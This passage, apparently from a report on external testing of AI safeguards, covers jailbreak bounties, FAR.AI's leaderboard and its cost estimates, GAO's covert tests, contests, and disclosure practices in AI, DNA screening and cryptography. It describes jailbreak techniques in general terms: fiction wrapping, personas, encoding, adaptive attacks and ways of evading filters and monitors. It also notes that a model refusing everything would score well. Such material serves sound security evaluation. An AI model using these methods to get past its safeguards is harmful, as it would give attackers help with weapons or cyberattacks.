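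This does not contradict the private result, since the filters, the questions and the attackers were all different. But it showed within days that universal jailbreaks existed, which the private bounty had not ruled out. Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak and recommended using other protections alongside them.

Anthropic first used the filters on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. That month Anthropic closed another bounty and moved its participants to an invitation-only program for attacking the filters on Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks extracted information about biological threats. These reports could reveal attacks whose inventors did not want to help the company.

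A successor to the filters followed in January 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), cites it as an example of a monitor that reads a model's internal signals. Such monitors can be harder to evade than text filters because, even if an attacker disguises a dangerous answer in code, the model still has to compute the answer, and the monitor may detect that. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has also opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks.

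### What it costs to break each model

Anthropic picked the questions and the definition of success for its own bounty. FAR.AI set the same test for four companies. In July 2026 it attacked their flagship models and estimated how much someone would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. The procedure had five steps:

1. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request, for example inside a piece of fiction. The others support it by giving the model a persona, encoding the text or sending a scripted follow-up.
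2. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.
3. The team tried every attack on eight forbidden requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.
4. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in an area, the team tried it on 24 new ones, again requiring it to work on half.
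5. The surviving attacks faced all 72 requests in the area. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

An attack that got answers to nine out of ten questions would have failed in Anthropic's bounty but would count as universal on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
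|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, which were not tailored to any particular model, 77% were universal against Grok in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. Expert and random attacks tended to do best against the same models in the same areas, which suggests that the expert exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

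Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every attack. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 closed a gap in biology, where the expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

These standings date from July. By November Google and OpenAI had released newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

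### How firm the prices are

FAR.AI calculated the $58 for Grok by dividing its total spending on random attacks by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every area. That overstates the result, because each of the 63 jailbreaks was universal in at least one area, but none was universal in biology.

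An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend on finding the first. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \times \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \times r.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one query, $K_1 = 8$ and $K = 103$ are the numbers of requests in the quick and full tests, and $\bar{s}$ is the share of candidates that pass the quick test. $N$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The fraction is therefore the number of candidates the attacker expects to try before one succeeds. The factor $r$ equals 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different, and rises if many are variations on one idea.

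As a made-up example, suppose a query costs 2 cents and 10% of candidates pass the quick test. The attacker then needs an average of 17.5 queries per candidate. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests and $r = 1$, finding a jailbreak takes 875 queries and costs $17.50. If most of the working jailbreaks are near-copies, so that $r = 5$, the cost rises to $87.50.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
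|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

By this measure, Gemini costs more than $300 to break in every area. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as the cheapest area in which to break Grok, at $24, but by this measure it is the most expensive area in which Grok failed. An attacker who skips the quick test would pay between $1,900 and $6,200 to break Gemini, except in biology. All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking is more reliable than the prices, since under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and the other two withstood the attacks.

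The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum that FAR.AI uses wherever it found no universal jailbreak. Claude and GPT received it in all five areas, and Grok and Gemini received it in biology, so it can't show which of them is safest.

### Zero out of 1,500

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, but the techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. If a share $q$ of the combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random ones would include none is

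$$(1-q)^{1000},$$

which is about 5% when $q$ is 0.3%. So the random test alone cannot rule out 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. This is a rough calculation, because the program spread its choices evenly across the 23 main techniques. The failure of the expert's 500 attacks is further evidence of strength, given how often they beat the other two models.

FAR.AI probably also undercounted jailbreaks. It used a language model to grade the answers, and the model missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a check against 600 human judgments. At that rate, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and would not count as universal. The check does offer some reassurance about the stronger companies, because people who read 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 under attack found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed ones.

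A more important limitation is that none of the attacks adapted. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking because they cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. According to FAR.AI, adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the models at the top. FAR.AI does use adaptive attacks elsewhere, and in September 2026 one got the coding agent Qoder to comply with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests.

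The leaderboard also scores models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a rival index on December 1 that also scores whether models answer harmless requests. Part of that index tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when attackers use common jailbreak techniques.

### A minimum standard

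Static tests are better suited to setting a minimum, because a failure is conclusive. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that none of these jailbreaks, or easily discovered combinations of them, can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Companies that fall short can be fairly sure that a competitor already does better, but meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure.

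The recommended defenses are public, and other companies already use them. They include filters on inputs and outputs, monitors on the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on such layered defenses. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, has studied attacks on AI for a decade. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible.

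A shared standard also makes companies easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Companies had mostly measured each new model against their own previous one.

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before the public release so that they could correct errors and improve their defenses. The public version leaves out operational details, but governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full report.

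### The model that wrote the exam

The leaderboard covers only models that companies run on their own servers, where they can add filters and monitors. To draft the forbidden requests, FAR.AI jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released Chinese model that is not on the leaderboard. Some of the requests were technical questions that two outside specialists then rated for realism and harm.

FAR.AI also used the jailbroken DeepSeek model to build a marking scheme for each of the 360 requests. The team collected ten answers per request, discarded those that were not compliant enough, and based the scheme on the rest. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Even so, a freely available model provided the reference answers for a test that Claude and GPT passed by refusing. An attacker who cannot break Claude can download a different model, which the filters on Anthropic's servers do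 not cover.

### Covert tests by Congress's auditor

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress, attacked the defenses of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible information for carrying out an attack. Two helped with a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped with attacks on the electrical grid, one using a drone and one using firearms.

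Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. The information was not new, but GAO estimated that assembling it without the platforms would have taken weeks or months.

FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it collected would work, but GAO did, through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

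GAO's tests cannot be used to rank the platforms, because the investigators assigned each one to a scenario at random, ran the test once, and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. But a single run is enough to prove that somebody can get past a safeguard. The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and have improved their safeguards since the spring.

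Claude and ChatGPT helped GAO's investigators in the spring, yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood FAR.AI's attacks in the summer. The companies had updated their products in the meantime, but the two tests also had different criteria for success. GAO needed one usable plan from each platform, and its investigators could keep trying after a refusal. FAR.AI sought a fixed method that worked on three quarters of the requests in an area. A model can therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still give a dangerous plan to someone who keeps trying for a few hours.

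### Contests and government institutes

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests and reuses the attacks participants invent. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 12 tries on Gemini and 50 on GPT. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the results harder for others to check.

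Large contests also show that a low success rate can still mean many successful attacks. On an older version of Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, the most resistant model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Attackers succeeded in 1.45% of their chats with it, which came to 1,636 successful attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models with its own specialists. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies reported that the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, which Davies credited to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were hardly any safer, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

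Seven hours of specialist work will deter a casual user but not an organized group. Anthropic's 3,000 hours came from a mixed crowd and may include less skilled work than a few professionals could do in a single day.

### What outsiders need to replace the developer

The tests differ in ways that affect how well they can substitute for a developer's own.

| Test | Could the attackers adapt? | Effort | Before the defense protected a commercial model? | Who published the results |
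|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | Yes | Over 3,000 hours | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's public challenge | Yes | Over 300,000 messages | Yes | Anthropic |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | No | Several hundred thousand prompts | No | FAR.AI |
| GAO's covert tests | Yes | Under 12 hours per platform | No | GAO |

Anthropic's bounties come closest to replacing an internal adaptive test, because participants could learn from failed attempts and the company could still change the filters before relying on them. FAR.AI and GAO, by contrast, tested products that millions of people were already using.

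Access is the hardest thing for outsiders to obtain. In all four tests, the attackers sent messages and read the replies, as an ordinary customer would. This is realistic, but a strong layer of defense can hide a weak one. Suppose a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks and a filter misses half of the harmful answers that remain. An outsider measures an attack success rate of 0.5% and may conclude that both layers are good. If the next version of the model refuses only 80%, the success rate rises to 10%, even though the filter hasn't changed. A developer could have found the weakness earlier by switching off the model's refusals and attacking the filter alone. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them a version with refusals switched off.

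Outsiders also succeed more often when they know how the defense works, as happened with the search attack on MELON in the 2025 retest. A company that doesn't want to publish its design can describe it to testers in confidence, though this raises the question of what they may say afterward.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publishing weaknesses. Each company receives reports in its own way, and its staff judge the findings in private, although the company has an incentive to play them down. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a company's terms of use, and legal protection for good-faith security research may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has run into these problems himself. If testers can publish only with the company's permission, customers can infer very little from their silence.

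Part of the disagreement is about which jailbreaks are serious. Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed scale exists and has proposed one for comment. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modeled on the one security experts use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a finding without explanation, although in this case the industry would be writing the scale for its own failures.

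Independent testers can have conflicts of interest too. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with companies it may also rank. It also benefits when people take outside testing seriously. FAR.AI reduces this concern by publishing its method, its error rates and results that embarrass two very large companies. GAO answers to Congress and does not need the companies' business, but it tested each platform only once and withheld details others would need to repeat the work.

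Payment affects who takes part and how long they persist. If a bounty pays only for success, participants risk earning nothing when the defense is strong, and the best attackers may give up first because their time is worth the most. Paying skilled people by the hour would cost more, but a failed attack would be more informative because the developer would know who had tried and for how long. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $150,000, ten times Anthropic's top prize. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the developer of a free art-protection tool probably could not.

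Hiring outsiders does not resolve the objection of a developer who thinks building attacks is wrong, because a bounty pays other people to build them. A private bounty is consistent with objecting only to publishing attacks. Developers who lack time or skill have no moral difficulty, but somebody still has to reproduce each reported jailbreak, find out why it worked, change the defense and invite the attackers to try again.

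## Findings shared in stages: DNA screening and cryptography

Outsiders who break a defense have to decide whom to tell, how much and when. FAR.AI gave AI companies its full report before publishing a redacted one, and researchers in other fields have restricted disclosure much more. A group led by Microsoft scientists found that AI-altered genes for dangerous proteins could pass DNA companies' screening, and worked on the problem confidentially for two years before publishing. Cryptographers normally publish attacks in full, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and would not name the algorithms.

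In all these cases, people who wanted better protection looked for the weakness themselves. They differed in how much they then published and how soon.

### Two years of confidential work on DNA screening

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that makes the DNA. These companies use software to check orders for known dangerous proteins, such as toxins. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describes DNA synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein.

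In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an AI safety workshop at the University of Washington. He, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker used AI to write alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin and sent them to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, read their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

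The first technical report is dated October 27, 2023, according to Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*. Microsoft says the researchers then spent ten months working confidentially with partners in several organizations to develop ways of attacking the software and "patches" to strengthen it. One partner was Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. Microsoft's feature article on the work, also titled *The Paraphrase Project*, credits Beal with developing safeguards to catch the reformulated toxins. So at least one developer of a defense helped respond to an adaptive attack on its own kind of product.

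In the full test, which was much larger than the first, the team used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands of the variants got through. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* on October 2, 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. By then, 23 months after the first report, the team had updated the software and screening companies had installed the patches. The team placed the sensitive material under managed access.

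### What the patch left open

The updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after AI design tools have altered their sequences. In the 2023 trial, the earlier version caught almost nothing. But the danger was smaller than the number of undetected variants suggested, because a protein designed on a computer may not work as a toxin once it is made.

Screening for altered versions of known proteins does not solve the problem of new ones, because a harmful protein designed from scratch might not resemble any known protein of concern. One scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting future synthetic proteins of concern is a significant challenge.

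Someone with suitable equipment can also make DNA without ordering it from a company. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, another of the study's researchers, explains that a 2023 US executive order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers. Screening a buyer once is weaker than screening every sequence, because a legitimate laboratory may later hire someone who would misuse the equipment.

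The patch itself needs adaptive testing. If its developers tune it on one collection of variants and then measure how many of those it catches, they have run a static test. An attacker with the same open-source design tools could try again against the patched software. This makes the team's attack methods useful, since screening companies can run them after every update.

Secrecy also meant that, for much of those two years, customers and governments relied on screening that a small group knew to be weak. A maker of screening software helped judge the fix, so some of the judges had an interest in its success. Outside skeptics would ordinarily correct for this by repeating the study, but here they first need permission to see the sensitive material.

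Whoever grants that permission has to distinguish rival software developers and academic skeptics from people who want to order a toxin. Reviewing requests too strictly leaves the results unchecked, while being too lenient protects the material little better than publishing it. Later proposals try to avoid a single yes-or-no decision. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 report in which Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, of the nonprofit NTI's biosecurity program, recommend matching access to the risk of each biological AI tool. In a screening study, this approach would let anyone see the detection rates but reserve the variants for people who build or test the software.

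### HAWK and the public test of a cipher

Cryptographers expect attacks to be public, so they would be suspicious of a designer who discouraged them. Nobody has an unconditional proof that the most widely used encryption and signature schemes are secure. Cryptographers trust these schemes because they believe certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and this belief becomes more reasonable as more experts try and fail to solve them.

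HAWK is an example of sharing findings in stages after an attack succeeds. It is a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a NIST process for choosing new standards. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK found with Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic had also given to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

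The attack roughly halves the "block size" needed to recover an equivalent secret key. The block size, $\beta$, is the size of the hardest subproblem the attacker has to solve. The cost grows exponentially with it, so halving $\beta$ reduces the cost to its square root:

$$2^{c\beta} \;\longrightarrow\; 2^{c\beta/2} = \sqrt{2^{c\beta}}.$$

A job that once needed $2^{128}$ steps, which is far out of reach, would need about $2^{64}$. That is still a lot of computing, but a well-funded organization could do it.

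HAWK's designers had helped Anthropic verify the result before publication. They confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). No production system used HAWK, so publication put nobody's data at risk. It also came before NIST could standardize a weak scheme. Replacing HAWK after standardization would have cost far more than $100,000.

Outsiders could also check the claim easily. The attack recovers keys for a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, and Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, notes that researchers can send the code to anyone who wants to try it. Anthropic's other result that day, a faster attack on a reduced form of the cipher AES, is harder to verify because nobody can run it to completion. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that it proves the theorem that matters.

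### An outside panel on the lattice results

HAWK is built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. So are ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that governments want everyone to adopt before large quantum computers arrive. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattices, including a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind these standards.

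This disclosure was more delicate than the one for HAWK because organizations were already installing the standards. Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication. These cryptographers belong to a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The panel released its own judgment the day the papers came out, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

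The panel found that the attack does not break either standard. The attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that its running time for a lattice of degree $n$, with a fixed number of components, is roughly

$$n^{c \log_2 n} = 2^{c(\log_2 n)^2}.$$

For an attack that takes exponential time, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. For this attack, the exponent grows only about 27%, because $(\log_2 n)^2$ rises from 64 to 81. Larger lattices would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

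But the panel estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards, which implies that the constant $c$ is very large, well over 15. The best earlier attacks need far fewer steps and are already impractical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping $n$ fixed at 256, and the new attack gains most as $n$ grows.

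The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

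Two weeks of private review did not slow the science much, and it let anyone who saw an alarming headline find an expert assessment the same day. The panel depended on Anthropic for early access, but the papers were public, so other cryptographers could contradict its assessment.

### A warning about unnamed algorithms

Five days later, on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement: while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. They lie in the underlying mathematics, so a lasting fix requires replacing the affected algorithms. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods,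 the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been holding private talks since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

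The first public warnings came on December 2 and seemed to contradict each other. The National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that Reuters could not reconcile the two. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but few readers could have known that the agencies meant this.

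Without more information, rumors spread, and some people online feared that the banking system and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. No algorithm had been named, so outsiders could not show that they were wrong. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged, shares in cybersecurity companies soared, and by the weekend a US official was assuring reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing".

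There was still a good case for withholding the details. The recommended response is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and an organization can start without knowing which old algorithm is weak. An attacker would gain a lot from knowing where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for moving their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organizations to act.

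Some people did need to know which algorithm was affected. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, for example, and owners could not tell from the statement whether those signatures were at risk. On December 8, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, and that Anthropic had found it in October and OpenAI had reproduced much of it in November. This is a weak source for such a large claim, but if the report is right, the plan to hide the algorithm's name worked for less than a week after the first warning.

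### Who gets to look for weaknesses

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 7 Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that the NSA is considering stricter controls, citing two unnamed people familiar with the plans. The proposals would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their research at the agency's request.

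OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results. But the NSA both protects American systems and breaks codes, so it may be slow to warn the public about a weakness it would like to use. A company that reports only to the NSA cannot rule this out. Sharing a finding with a second body that does not break codes would reduce the risk, but the finding could then leak from one more place.

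Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Yet in the same statement they promise stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards will hinder criminals but may also hinder university researchers who want to test a scheme before the public relies on it. If outsiders cannot use the best tools, their failure to break a scheme is a weaker reason to trust it than before.

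### Checking a claim whose details are secret

Readers could check the HAWK attack by running it and the lattice attack by reading the papers. For the December findings, they must trust somebody who has seen the evidence. Two companies making the claim is more persuasive than one, but less so if OpenAI was reproducing a result it already knew. The US government took the findings seriously enough to warn the public, but it also helped decide how much the public would learn.

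Researchers with a working attack can prove that they have one without revealing the method. If outsiders choose a fresh test key and the researchers produce a valid signature for it, the outsiders know that the researchers can forge signatures. This kind of proof is not possible for a theoretical weakness that nobody can yet exploit, which may be the situation here.

A company can also publish a digital fingerprint of its secret report, a short string computed from the whole text. When the company releases the report, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text has not changed. This would settle arguments about who knew what and when, but it would not show before the release whether the report was correct. To show that, the company needs a review panel that can see the details and is free to publish an unfavorable verdict.

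### When a head start helps

| Finding | Already in use? | Remedy | Who heard first | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Yes | Patches, after months of work | Screening companies and officials | Results, with sensitive material under managed access |
| HAWK | No | Withdraw the scheme | Its designers | The full attack |
| Lattice attack | Yes | None needed yet | Several cryptographers | Full papers and an expert assessment |
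| December weaknesses | Yes | Existing replacement standards | US government | A warning without names or methods |

Whether people already rely on a system matters most. After that, the choice depends on how quickly they can protect themselves and whether a warning tells them enough to begin. A rough calculation shows how these fit together. Let $T_a$ be the average time before a dangerous attacker finds the weakness independently, and $T_f$ the average time a user takes to fix or replace the system. If both happen at constant rates, the expected share of systems still exposed when the attacker arrives is

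$$\frac{T_f}{T_a + T_f}.$$

If an attacker needs 50 months on average and users can install a patch in two months, only about 4% of systems are still exposed when the attack comes. If users must instead replace the system, which takes 36 months, the figure is 42%. Publishing the whole attack on the first day brings $T_a$ close to zero and exposes nearly everyone. If no fix exists, $T_f$ is infinite and a head start only postpones the harm.

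A warning can help attackers by revealing that there is something to find. Suppose it halves the time they need to find it, to 25 months, but frightens users into finishing their migration in 12 months instead of 36. The exposed share then falls from 42% to 32%, so the warning is worthwhile. If users ignore it and still take 36 months, the share rises to 59%. An alarming but vague warning therefore needs instructions that help users migrate quickly, such as the specific steps that the NSA published.

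The formula leaves out harm that a fix cannot undo. Someone who recorded encrypted messages last year can keep them until there is a way to read them, and no fix the sender installs in the meantime will protect those messages.

### How AI safeguards compare

Coordinated disclosure works well for filters on a company's own servers. Only a few companies need to be warned, and each can update its filters for every user at once, so $T_f$ may be days or weeks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking was published six weeks or more after the private warning. That delay looks reasonable by this standard, but two years would be hard to justify. If a universal jailbreak works on several companies' models, all of them need the warning, as the DNA companies did.

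Users of old cryptography can switch to standards built on different mathematics, but a company whose AI filter fails usually has no comparably independent replacement. It can train the filter on the new jailbreak, much as developers patch DNA screening software, but an attacker may then find a close variant. The advice to make components easy to replace applies here too. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this kind of agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, as the real measure of readiness.

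Openly released models meet fewer of the conditions because copies already downloaded stay vulnerable. The same was true of pictures that forgers had copied before Glaze's developers received advance notice of an attack. Delaying disclosure protects little in such cases, but users can still change what they do next, so they should hear promptly that the defense has failed. The working attack code can stay under managed access.

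A new defense that is described in a conference paper and has no users is in the same position as HAWK. Its developers should have a chance to check the attack, but after that there is little reason to delay publication. Tramèr and colleagues did much the same with the thirteen defenses they broke in 2020. A developer who finds such a weakness privately can withdraw the defense, as HAWK's designers did.

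Researchers can also easily demonstrate a jailbreak without revealing how it works. A trusted judge can choose new requests, give them to the researchers and read the model's answers. As in a private test, the requests can be about a harmless topic that has been blocked for the demonstration instead of a dangerous one.

Failed attacks are harder to assess. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. Developers of AI defenses could publish the same information without releasing any attacks.

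## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the US suspension order

In June 2026, the US government learned from Amazon that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. About a day later, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the model off for everyone. Anthropic had spent weeks trying to break the safeguards, paid others to try, and published what they found, so this was not a case of a developer refusing to attack its own defense.

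### From Project Glasswing to a public release

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In April, Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders, so they could repair important software before criminals had a similar tool. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of the details.

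Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

On June 9 Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Those filters mattered a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

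The cybersecurity filters follow the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A monitor reads the model's internal signals in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it.

### What attackers found before the release

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that its older models could usually complete. If an attacker failed to get Fable 5 to complete one, the reason was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Some testers attacked Fable 5, while others attacked Opus 4.8 protected by very similar safeguards.

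| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
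| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |

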